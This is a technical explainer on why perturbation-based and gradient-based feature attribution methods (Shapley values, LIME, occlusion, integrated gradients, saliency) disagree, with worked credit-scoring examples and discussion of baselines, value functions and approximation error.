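# Perturbation-based and gradient-based feature attribution: why they disagree on tabular and sequential models

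## What feature attribution does and how the two families differ

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A model here is any function f that takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a number. For a loan application, f might return the risk of default. An attribution method then gives each feature on the form, such as income, missed payments or age, a number that measures its share of that applicant's result. These numbers, called attributions, apply only to that prediction, and a feature that dominates one applicant's result may hardly matter for another's.

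The number under explanation is the score. Classifiers offer a choice here: they first compute an unbounded number for each class, the logit, and then squeeze it into a probability between 0 and 1. Either can serve as the score. The application in hand is the explained input, x. Most methods also need a baseline, x′, a reference input to compare it with, which might be a row of zeros, the average applicant, or a whole sample of past applicants over which the method averages. A method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to the gap between the two scores:

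φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and d is the number of features. Other papers call the same property efficiency, summation-to-delta or local accuracy.

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, and each column has a fixed meaning and usually its own unit. The German Credit dataset, a standard test bed, describes 1,000 loan applicants in twenty columns. In sequential data, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, the order carries information. It is less obvious what counts as one feature in sequential data than in a table. A language model turns each word into a long vector of numbers, so an attribution method that works on these numbers produces many values per word, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

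### Two families and one shared name

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, divide the popular methods into perturbation-based and gradient-based ones.

A perturbation method changes the input, runs the model again and records how the score changes. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value. LIME alters many features at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Shapley-value methods, which come from game theory, average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones. These methods require no knowledge of the model's internals, so they work on decision trees as well as neural networks. They can be slow, because every altered input requires another run. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Better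 Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a single image can take hours, and that the result depends heavily on the number of features removed together.

A gradient method uses derivatives, which measure how fast the score changes as a feature changes by a tiny amount. Saliency takes the derivative at the input being explained. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. DeepLIFT sends differences from the baseline back through the network layer by layer, using a substitute for the derivative at each step. These methods are fast because one backward pass covers all the features, but they only work on models that allow such a pass.

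The name SHAP covers methods from both families, which causes a good deal of confusion. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP values as a single quantity, the Shapley values of the model's expected score given the features that are present, along with several ways to estimate it. Kernel SHAP perturbs inputs and fits a weighted regression, while Deep SHAP passes DeepLIFT's multipliers backward through the network. SHAP's *API Reference* lists separate explainers for trees, linear models and deep networks, and a wrapper that runs LIME. It describes the library's DeepExplainer as an enhanced version of DeepLIFT. GradientExplainer computes expected gradients, a variant of IG that draws its baselines at random from background data. Plain IG values, according to the SHAP documentation, "are a bit different from SHAP values". The Captum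 library has a GradientShap that adds noise to the input, picks a random baseline and a random point between the two, takes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline. It then averages the results over many such draws.

A paper that compares "SHAP with integrated gradients" may be comparing two gradient methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes a gradient method for tabular data and benchmarks it against older ones, runs SHAP as DeepExplainer. Krishna and colleagues used Kernel SHAP, which is a perturbation method. Although both studies call their method SHAP, their results address different questions.

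### Sensitivity and contribution

A simple linear model is enough to show a disagreement. A lender's risk score is f = 2a + 10b, where a is the number of missed payments and b is the fraction of the credit limit in use. An applicant who has missed three payments and uses a tenth of the limit has a = 3 and b = 0.1, so the score is 7. The baseline is no missed payments and no credit in use, so a = 0, b = 0 and the score is 0.

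Saliency gives the slopes, (2, 10), which make credit use (b) five times as important as missed payments (a). Occlusion reverses that ranking. Setting a to zero lowers the score from 7 to 1, a loss of 6, and setting b to zero lowers it from 7 to 6, a loss of 1, so the attributions are (6, 1). Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with absent features set to the fixed baseline, also gives (6, 1), because a adds 6 and b adds 1 in either order. IG gives (6, 1) too, because the slopes are constant along the line from baseline to input, so the attributions are 2 × 3 = 6 and 10 × 0.1 = 1. The (6, 1) attributions sum to 7, as completeness requires.

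The method that disagrees with the others is a gradient method, but its close relative IG agrees with the perturbation methods. None of the results is wrong. A slope measures sensitivity, which is how the score would respond to a small further change, while the pair (6, 1) measures contribution, which is how much of the distance between this applicant and the baseline each feature accounts for. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a model of two investments that return 1.05 and 10 per unit of money. The slopes alone cannot show which investment produced more capital, because that also depends on the amounts invested. They call sensitivity attributions local and contribution attributions global, which can be confusing because most of the field uses "local" for an explanation of one prediction and "global" for an explanation of the whole model.

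Sensitivity is also a weak way to compare the columns of a table, because slopes depend on units and columns rarely share the same unit. If the lender records credit use in percent, b becomes 10 and its weight becomes 0.1. The model is the same and the contributions are still (6, 1), but the slopes are now (2, 0.1), so saliency ranks missed payments first.

The split also appears in real data. On a tabular dataset of criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients and IG consistently showed strong disagreement, while IG and gradient × input (the slope at x times the feature's value) consistently agreed. Pooling the gradient methods to compare them with the perturbation methods therefore mixes differences in what the methods measure with differences in how they compute it.

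### How to measure agreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement. Twenty-four said that raw attribution values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns regression coefficients while SHAP returns shares that sum to a probability. They look instead at which features rank highest, in what order, and with what sign. Three of the standard measures are based on these criteria.

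- Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k largest attributions, by absolute size, that two explanations have in common.
- Sign agreement is stricter, and counts a shared top-k feature only if it has the same sign in both.
- Spearman rank correlation covers the whole list. With n features and no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order.

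Saliency's scores (2, 10) and the contributions (6, 1) disagree completely or agree perfectly, depending on the measure. Their Spearman correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, and their top-1 overlap is 0, but their top-2 overlap and their sign agreement among the top two are both 1.

Each measure has a weakness. Spearman correlation gives a swap between two negligible features the same weight as a swap between the two most important ones. This is a problem for long texts in which most words have attributions near zero.

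Top-k overlap ignores order within the top group, and its minimum possible value depends on k. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for their table of defendants. Two such sets must share at least three features, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 5/7, or about 0.71. For news sentences, they used the top 11 words, a quarter of the average length, so random rankings would average about 0.25. They found more disagreement on text than on tables, on other measures as well as top-k overlap, and suggested that disagreement may grow with the number of features. That may well be right, but part of any drop in top-k overlap between tables and text reflects the lower overlap expected by chance.

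Sign agreement can't be measured when a method discards signs. *AGOP-IxG* takes absolute values and rescales them to sum to 1, so its figures can't be used to compare direction. Signs can also differ without contradiction, because the same feature can have a positive slope, meaning that raising it would raise the score, and a negative contribution, meaning that its value pushed the score below the baseline's.

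High agreement on any of these measures does not show that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model uses. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found methods that agreed well with one another but poorly with the effects of intervening on the features.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their other settings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state this principle and list the settings as the baseline, the value function (the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are present), the path and the distribution of perturbations. Read strictly, the principle would forbid comparing Shapley values with IG, since Shapley values have no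 path. Their working protocol is more usable. It is to check that both methods explain the same output over the same features, compare the baselines and value functions, measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget, and report a substantive disagreement only if all of that matches.

The lender's model shows how much hangs on this. The table gives each attribution as a pair (a, b).

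| Method | Score f, baseline (0, 0) | Score f, baseline (2, 0.5) | Probability, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (2, 10) | (2, 10) | (0.002, 0.009) |
| Occlusion | (6, 1) | (2, −4) | (0.27, 0.002) |
| Baseline Shapley | (6, 1) | (2, −4) | (0.38, 0.12) |
| Integrated gradients | (6, 1) | (2, −4) | (0.43, 0.07) |

In the middle column the baseline is an average applicant who has missed two payments and uses half the limit, with a score of 9. The explained applicant is 2 points safer than that. The extra missed payment adds 2 and the low credit use subtracts 4, so credit use is now the top feature. If a study used the average applicant as the baseline for SHAP and a row of zeros for IG, it would report that the methods disagree on the top feature, the ranking and the sign of b, even though they are mathematically identical for this model. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based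 xAI*, a 2026 paper on detecting floods in radar images, traces disagreement to parameter choices within a single method as well as to the choice of method.

The last column keeps the zero baseline but treats f as a logit and explains the probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is 0.999 for the applicant and 0.5 for the baseline. The curve is almost flat near the top, so removing b while a is still in place hardly lowers the probability. Occlusion therefore gives b almost nothing, and its two attributions sum to 0.27, although the gap to explain is 0.50. Baseline Shapley and IG both account for the full gap but divide it differently. The three methods agreed on the logit but give different attributions for the probability, even though only the output being explained has changed.

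The rank-based measures also don't capture differences in size. In this case, baseline Shapley gives b about 60 percent more credit than IG does, but every measure above would show perfect agreement because the order, the signs and the top feature all match. The data scientists' objection to comparing raw values doesn't apply here. When two methods satisfy completeness for the same score and baseline, they divide the same total, so one attribution can be subtracted from the other.

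With more than two classes, the class with the highest score at x may not keep the highest score all the way to the baseline. A program that explains whichever class scores highest at each point would then switch outputs partway. *AGOP-IxG* avoids this by explaining the class predicted at x along the whole path.

The last artificial source of disagreement is sampling error. According to SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer, 100 background rows give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one, with error shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the number of rows. IG approximates its integral with a finite sum, often of 50 steps. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably or used far more than earlier work recommended. Checks like this ought to come before any claim about the methods themselves.

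Xie and Al-Moubayed come close to meeting all of these conditions, and their study shows how hard it is to meet every one. They trained classifiers to recognize positive film reviews from features inside GPT-2, a small language model, and used every method to explain the same scalar. On a linear classifier, SHAP, IG and gradient × (input − baseline) coincided, with a Spearman correlation of 1.000 across 1,301 features. The algebra guarantees this result, so they present it as a check on the code. On a small neural network, where they ran SHAP as DeepExplainer, the correlation between IG and SHAP fell to 0.617. But SHAP averaged over 100 background rows, while IG started from the mean of those rows. These baselines are equivalent for a linear model, but for a nonlinear model the average score across the rows generally differs from the score at their mean, so the difference in baselines may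 explain some of the fall.

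## Removing a feature: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, gives each feature the drop in the score that follows when its baseline value replaces its actual one:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version of occlusion for images, which involves moving a grey square across a photograph and monitoring the classifier's output to check whether the network had found the object or was relying on the background. On a table with d columns, occlusion needs d + 1 runs of the model, and it involves no randomness if the baseline is fixed.

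Occlusion works poorly when two features can do the same job. Suppose a lender's system flags an application (f = 1) if the applicant has a past default (a = 1) or a past bankruptcy (b = 1), and returns 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both and a baseline with neither, removing either mark leaves the other, so the application is still flagged. Occlusion gives (0, 0), although the gap to explain is 1. If the system flagged only applicants with both marks, removing either one would clear this applicant, and occlusion would give (1, 1), twice the gap. Occlusion removes each feature while keeping all the others, so it misses features that can substitute for each other and double-counts features that only have an effect together.

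### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley values avoid both errors by testing each feature in every possible company. The original problem in game theory was to divide a team's earnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the idea to single predictions, with feature values as the players. Let v(S) be the value function's output for a set S of present features, called a coalition. The Shapley value of feature i is

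φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The fraction makes sense if the features arrive one at a time in random order. There are d! possible orders, and in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them the features that arrive before i are exactly those in S. So the fraction is the chance that i finds S already in place, and φᵢ is the average amount that i adds over all orders.

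The flagging example has two possible orders. Adding the default first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the bankruptcy next changes nothing, so the default gets a credit of 1 and the bankruptcy gets 0. In the other order, the credits are reversed. Each feature's average credit is therefore ½, and the two averages sum to the gap of 1.

Under the stricter rule, where the system needs both marks, each mark's Shapley value is also ½, because whichever feature is added last gets the 1. Shapley values therefore don't distinguish a rule that needs either mark from one that needs both. Occlusion does, giving (0, 0) when either mark is enough and (1, 1) when both are necessary, although neither pair sums to 1.

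### What an absent feature becomes

Most models can't run with a column missing, so the analyst has to choose how to define v(S). Three definitions are common. In each, x_S denotes the applicant's own values for the features in S, and the remaining slots hold replacement values.

- The fixed-baseline value function takes every absent feature from one reference input: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). This gives baseline Shapley.
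- The marginal value function averages over replacements from the data, ignoring the features that are present: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Many papers call it interventional.
- The conditional value function averages only over replacements that go with the present values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Another name for it is observational.

The lender's risk score from the previous section, f = 2a + 10b, shows the difference. The same applicant has a = 3 missed payments and is using b = 0.1 of the credit limit. The background data are four past applicants with (a, b) values of (0, 0.2), (2, 0.4), (3, 0.6) and (3, 0.8).

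| Value function | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a, b}) | Attributions (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | (6, 1) |
| Marginal | 9 | 11 | 5 | 7 | (2, −4) |
| Conditional, b within 0.15 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 7 | (5, −7) |
| Conditional, b within 0.35 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 7 | (4, −6) |

For v({a}), the marginal function keeps a = 3 and averages b over all four rows, which gives 6 + 5 = 11. The conditional function averages b over only the two rows with three missed payments. Those applicants use more of their credit, so the result is 13. The two functions are equal when the features are independent and differ when they are correlated.

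The conditional function needs two rows in the table because nobody in the data uses exactly a tenth of their limit. The analyst has to decide how close a match must be, and the attributions depend on that decision. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which few people in any dataset will share. Analysts can instead assume that the data follow a Gaussian distribution, or train a second model to predict the first one's output from partial inputs. The error of either method is hard to measure because nobody knows the true conditional expectation outside synthetic data.

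In the extreme case, conditional Shapley values fail to distinguish between features at all. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model of diabetes progression with ten inputs and found that a tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten conditional attributions identical. Once every value is unique, fixing any single feature leaves only the patient being explained. The first feature fixed in each ordering therefore receives the whole difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction, and averaging over all orderings gives each feature a tenth of it.

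A fixed baseline needs no estimation, but the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For the same man and the same predictions, an all-zeros baseline gives gender an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1. An average baseline removes this dependence on coding but makes the reference person half male and half female.

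The marginal function's Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over all background rows. Averaging over randomly drawn rows gives an unbiased estimate of them.

SHAP involves two of these definitions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional function, but because it is hard to compute, they substitute the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal function is the right definition. They reason that a model is a program whose inputs cause its output, and setting one input by hand does not change the distribution of the others. On this view, approximating the conditional expectation more closely moves SHAP further from the right definition. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional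 data*, prefer conditional methods, because mixing values from two people can produce a person who could not exist. Chen and colleagues defend marginal values for describing what the model computes and conditional values for finding out what information it depends on. That seems the most sensible position, but it means that an attribution labelled "SHAP" is hard to interpret without knowing which function produced it.

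### Sampling orders

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on all 2^d coalitions. German Credit has twenty columns, which gives 1,048,576 coalitions. With the marginal function and 100 background rows, explaining one applicant requires about 105 million model runs.

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random sample of them. For each order, the program starts with every feature absent, adds them one by one and records each change in v. The changes along one order add up to v(all) − v(∅), so completeness holds even after a single order. Each order of 20 features requires 19 new coalitions, because all orders share the empty and full coalitions. A hundred orders need about 1,900 coalitions. With 100 background rows, that is roughly 190,000 model runs.

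Following each random order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. If the model contains only effects of single features and of pairs, each pair's joint effect is credited to whichever feature comes later in the order. Reversing the order credits it to the other feature, so the average splits the effect equally, as the Shapley value does. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that one order and its reverse give the exact answer for such models. It also shows that, in general, the sampling errors approach a normal distribution, which lets users put error bars on an attribution.

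Sampling error comes from the choice of coalitions and the choice of background rows. Repeating the calculation with a new random seed but the same background sample reveals only the error from the coalitions, so an attribution that looks stable across seeds can still change with a different background sample.

### Fitting a line: LIME and KernelSHAP

The original version of LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), represents each perturbed copy of the input as a string of ones and zeros marking which parts, such as the words of a text, are present. It runs the model on every copy and weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. It then selects up to K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and fits a weighted linear regression using only those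 parts. The coefficients are the attributions, and any part not selected gets zero.

LIME runs the model once per sample, regardless of the number of features. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes. Because the samples are random, a second run can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty.

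The width σ matters as much as the sampling. For the applicant with a default and a bankruptcy, either of which raises the flag, LIME can try all four combinations and keep both features. If each removal multiplies a copy's weight by r, the regression then gives each feature a coefficient of r/(1 + r). A very wide kernel, with r close to 1, yields about ½ each, which matches the Shapley value. If each removal halves the weight, the coefficients are ⅓ each. As the kernel narrows, they shrink toward 0, the value occlusion gives. So even without sampling error, LIME and the Shapley value can disagree about a model with two yes-or-no inputs solely because of the kernel width, which has no obviously correct setting.

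KernelSHAP is the same regression with a different set of weights. It fits β₀ + Σβᵢ, with the sum taken over the features in S, to v(S) by least squares, and gives each coalition the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights and no penalty term, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to pass through both and so guarantees completeness. Among the rest, very small and very large coalitions count most. With twenty features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten about a millionth.

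In the flagging example, the fit must satisfy β₀ = 0 and β_a + β_b = 1. The two remaining coalitions, a alone and b alone, both have v = 1 and equal weight, so the closest fit is β_a = β_b = ½. LIME's exponential weights don't force the fit to match v exactly at either the empty or the full coalition. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of kernel significantly changes how much credit each feature gets for non-linear effects.

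In practice KernelSHAP samples coalitions too, and each one it evaluates helps to estimate every coefficient. Chen and colleagues compared the main estimators on boosted-tree models, where they could compute the exact answer. With 10 and with 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest. With 280 features, it converged more slowly than adaptive methods, which estimate each feature separately and draw more samples for those whose contributions vary most. The researchers suspected that the many irrelevant columns were the cause, so they added 100 dummy columns to the ten-feature dataset. The adaptive methods were again affected least.

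Sampling makes less sense for tables with few features. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so a program can evaluate them all. A sampler that draws with replacement repeats some coalitions, and *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) points out that its estimates can remain inaccurate even after 2^d draws, where d is the number of features.

### TreeSHAP and its two variants

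Decision trees make it possible to compute Shapley values without sampling coalitions. A leaf returns its value only if every condition on the path from the root holds. Interventional TreeSHAP compares the applicant with one background row at a time. For a given leaf, let p be the number of features on which only the applicant meets the path's conditions, and q the number on which only the background row does. A mixture of the two rows reaches the leaf exactly when it takes all p features from the applicant and all q from the background row. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) derives the Shapley values in closed form. Each of the p features receives the leaf's value times (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!, and each of the q features receives minus the leaf's value times p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!. Features that don't affect whether the leaf is reached receive zero.

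The program adds these amounts over all leaves and trees and averages over the background rows. The amount of computation grows with the number of trees, leaves and background rows, but not exponentially with the number of columns. The result is exact for the chosen background sample, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of rows.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the original variant, does not use background rows. It follows the applicant's branch when the tree splits on a present feature, and when the tree splits on an absent one, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), which introduced the algorithm, gives a running time proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. Newer work keeps the same value function and speeds up the arithmetic. *QuadraSHAP* (2026)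 computes each leaf's share as an integral of a polynomial, and needs only about half as many evaluation points as there are distinct features on the path.

The branch-weighting rule makes the computation fast, but it amounts to a fourth value function. Its designers meant it to approximate the conditional one, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that in general it matches neither the conditional nor the marginal function, however large the training set.

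Their example uses two trees that compute the same function of two inputs. The output is 2.03 when x₂ is negative. When x₂ is positive, it is 1 for negative x₁ and 2 for positive x₁. One tree splits on x₂ first and the other on x₁ first. For any input with negative x₁ and positive x₂, the attributions are as follows.

| Variant | Tree that splits on x₂ first | Tree that splits on x₁ first |
|---|---|---|
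| Path-dependent | (−0.490, −0.250) | (−0.287, −0.453) |
| Marginal | (−0.395, −0.345) | (−0.395, −0.345) |

The two trees give the same prediction on every input, but the path-dependent variant assigns them different top features for at least 27 percent of the data. Training could plausibly produce either tree, because Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that both first splits score almost equally on the usual splitting criteria. This is a strong reason to use the interventional variant when explaining what the model computes. That variant was also the SHAP library's default when they wrote.

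### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Advocates of SHAP often cite Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only one additive attribution satisfies completeness, missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a change in the model makes a feature add at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution doesn't fall. The theorem alone doesn't show that a method is wrong whenever it disagrees with SHAP.

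Sundararajan and Najmi found a gap in the theorem's statement. A simplified version of their counterexample uses f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. A rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 satisfies all three conditions but gives all the credit to x₃, whereas the Shapley values are ⅓ each. Requiring interchangeable features to get equal shares fixes the theorem.

Their larger objection still holds after the repair. The axioms constrain how to divide a game's total value once v is specified for every coalition, but not how the analyst builds v from the model. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two binary features that are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model f = x₁ that does not use x₂. For the input (1, 1), the conditional function gives attributions of (¼, ¼), the marginal function gives (½, 0), and a baseline of zeros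 gives (1, 0).

Each of these is the unique Shapley value of its own game, so all three satisfy the dummy axiom, which gives nothing to a player who never contributes. Under the conditional function, learning x₂ reveals x₁ and raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so x₂ contributes to the game even though it does not affect the program's output. The same thing happened in the diabetes model, where seven of the ten features had zero coefficients but nonzero conditional attributions.

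One could instead impose the axioms on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi do this for methods that compare the explained input with a single baseline, and find that the usual axioms leave infinitely many candidates. Baseline Shapley becomes unique only after they add two more conditions. The first is that attributions must not depend on a feature's units or zero point. The second is that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Replacing the second condition with a different one singles out integrated gradients instead. The theorem does not determine the baseline, so the analyst still has to supply it.

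The choice of baseline matters to lenders because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only factors the applicant could change. With a baseline drawn from all past applicants, age could rank first for the same person and model.

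## Using the gradient: saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

When a model has a usable gradient, which decision trees do not, one backward pass uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of the score with respect to every feature. That pass takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs, however many columns the table has. With a single baseline on German Credit, which has twenty columns, estimating Shapley values from a hundred sampled feature orders takes about 1,900 runs, while integrated gradients often takes about 50 forward and backward passes.

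### The slope at the input

Saliency gives each feature the derivative of the score at the explained input:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, at x

Some versions of saliency take the absolute value of the gradient, which hides whether a feature counts for or against a class. Ancona and colleagues leave saliency out of their comparison for that reason. Saliency also uses no baseline, so there is no difference from a baseline output for its attributions to add up to.

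Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, at x

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, describes gradient × input as a first-order Taylor approximation of the change in the score when the input goes to zero, which extends the slope at x in a straight line to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method therefore has an implicit baseline of zeros. For any other baseline x′, the factor xᵢ becomes xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

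Gradient × input satisfies completeness if the model is linear or is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) without constant terms. A ReLU turns an input z into max(0, z), so doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. Most networks have constant terms, though, and then a tiny change in the input can change the attribution a lot. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the score is max(0, x − 10). When x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the score rises from 0 to 0.01, but the attribution rises from 0 to 10.01.

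Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, gives the same numbers as gradient × input when every nonlinearity is a ReLU. Their agreement on such a network is therefore not independent evidence for either method.

Slopes can also change erratically from one point to the next. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. Their remedy is to average the slopes over n copies of the input with random noise added:

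φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, at x + εₖ

where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input's range, and they saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, because no ground truth was available, so their evidence is that the pictures look more coherent. On a table, a single σ would make no sense, since noise that barely changes an income in dollars would swamp a fraction of a credit limit. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, averaged over a neighborhood of x (which links it to LIME), and it does not satisfy completeness.

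### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-feature model to show what a slope at x can miss:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the score rises by 1, entirely because of x, the only feature. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so saliency and gradient × input both give 0. SmoothGrad gives an average slope of only about 0.006, because with noise at 20 percent of the range from 0 to 2, about 0.6 percent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1.

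Saturation affects occlusion as well as gradients. The previous section's lender flagged applicants with a past default (a) or a past bankruptcy (b), and a network can compute that rule as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). Shrikumar and colleagues use the same small network as their main illustration. For an applicant with both marks, the slopes are zero, so saliency gives (0, 0), as occlusion did. Neither method changes the application enough to reach the region where the marks affect the output.

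### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients collects slopes all the way from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the input being explained. In between, every feature has moved a fraction α of the way from its baseline value to its input value. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

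Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, the score changes at a rate of Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and adding up that rate over the whole line gives f(x) − f(x′). IG does the same addition but keeps a separate total for each feature.

Any other smooth path between the two points would also give complete attributions, but with different values. If the path raised a fully before raising b, the default would get all the credit for the flag and the bankruptcy none. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal values. Averaging over several paths can also do this.

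### Approximating the integral

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line:

φᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the attributions approximately add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, and increasing the number of steps, m, if they don't.

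The sum is inaccurate when most of the change in the score happens over a short stretch of the line. Suppose a score is 0 when a is below 0.515, 1 when a is above 0.525, and rises linearly with slope 100 in between. The input is a = 1 and the baseline is 0, so the true attribution is 1. With 50 steps, the points are 0.02 apart, and only the one at 0.52 falls within the rise. It contributes 100/50, so the computed attribution is 2. If the rise ran from 0.545 to 0.555 instead, no point would fall within it and the computed attribution would be 0.

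Checking the total would expose either error alone, but not both when they occur together. Suppose the score is the sum of two such rises, the first in a and the second in b. The true attributions are (1, 1), but 50 steps give (2, 0), which has the same total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the shortfall in completeness equals the error of the numerical integral, but this applies to the integral for all features combined, so errors in separate features can still cancel. Comparing the attributions at two step counts is a better check, because 100 steps place one point on each rise and give (1, 1).

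Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem in real networks. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant until some unit switches on or off, so they located every switch along the line and computed the integral exactly by adding up the pieces. On three networks trained on small photographs, the usual approximation had a mean relative error of 24 to 45 percent compared with the exact values, even with enough steps for the attributions to add up to about the right total.

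Using more steps solves the problem with a moderate amount of computation. Among images that needed no more than 1,000 steps, the usual sum came within 5 percent after an average of 137 to 269 steps, even though the line crossed thousands of linear pieces. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight, needed 92 to 223 steps but was less accurate than the usual sum for some images.

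*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) states that, if the gradient changes smoothly, the error in the total is at most L‖x − x′‖²/(2m), where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the path, ‖x − x′‖ is the path's length and m is the number of steps. Doubling the steps therefore halves the bound. A steep threshold makes L very large, and the bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks because their gradients jump. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) uses a similar bound to place the points closer together where the gradient changes fast.

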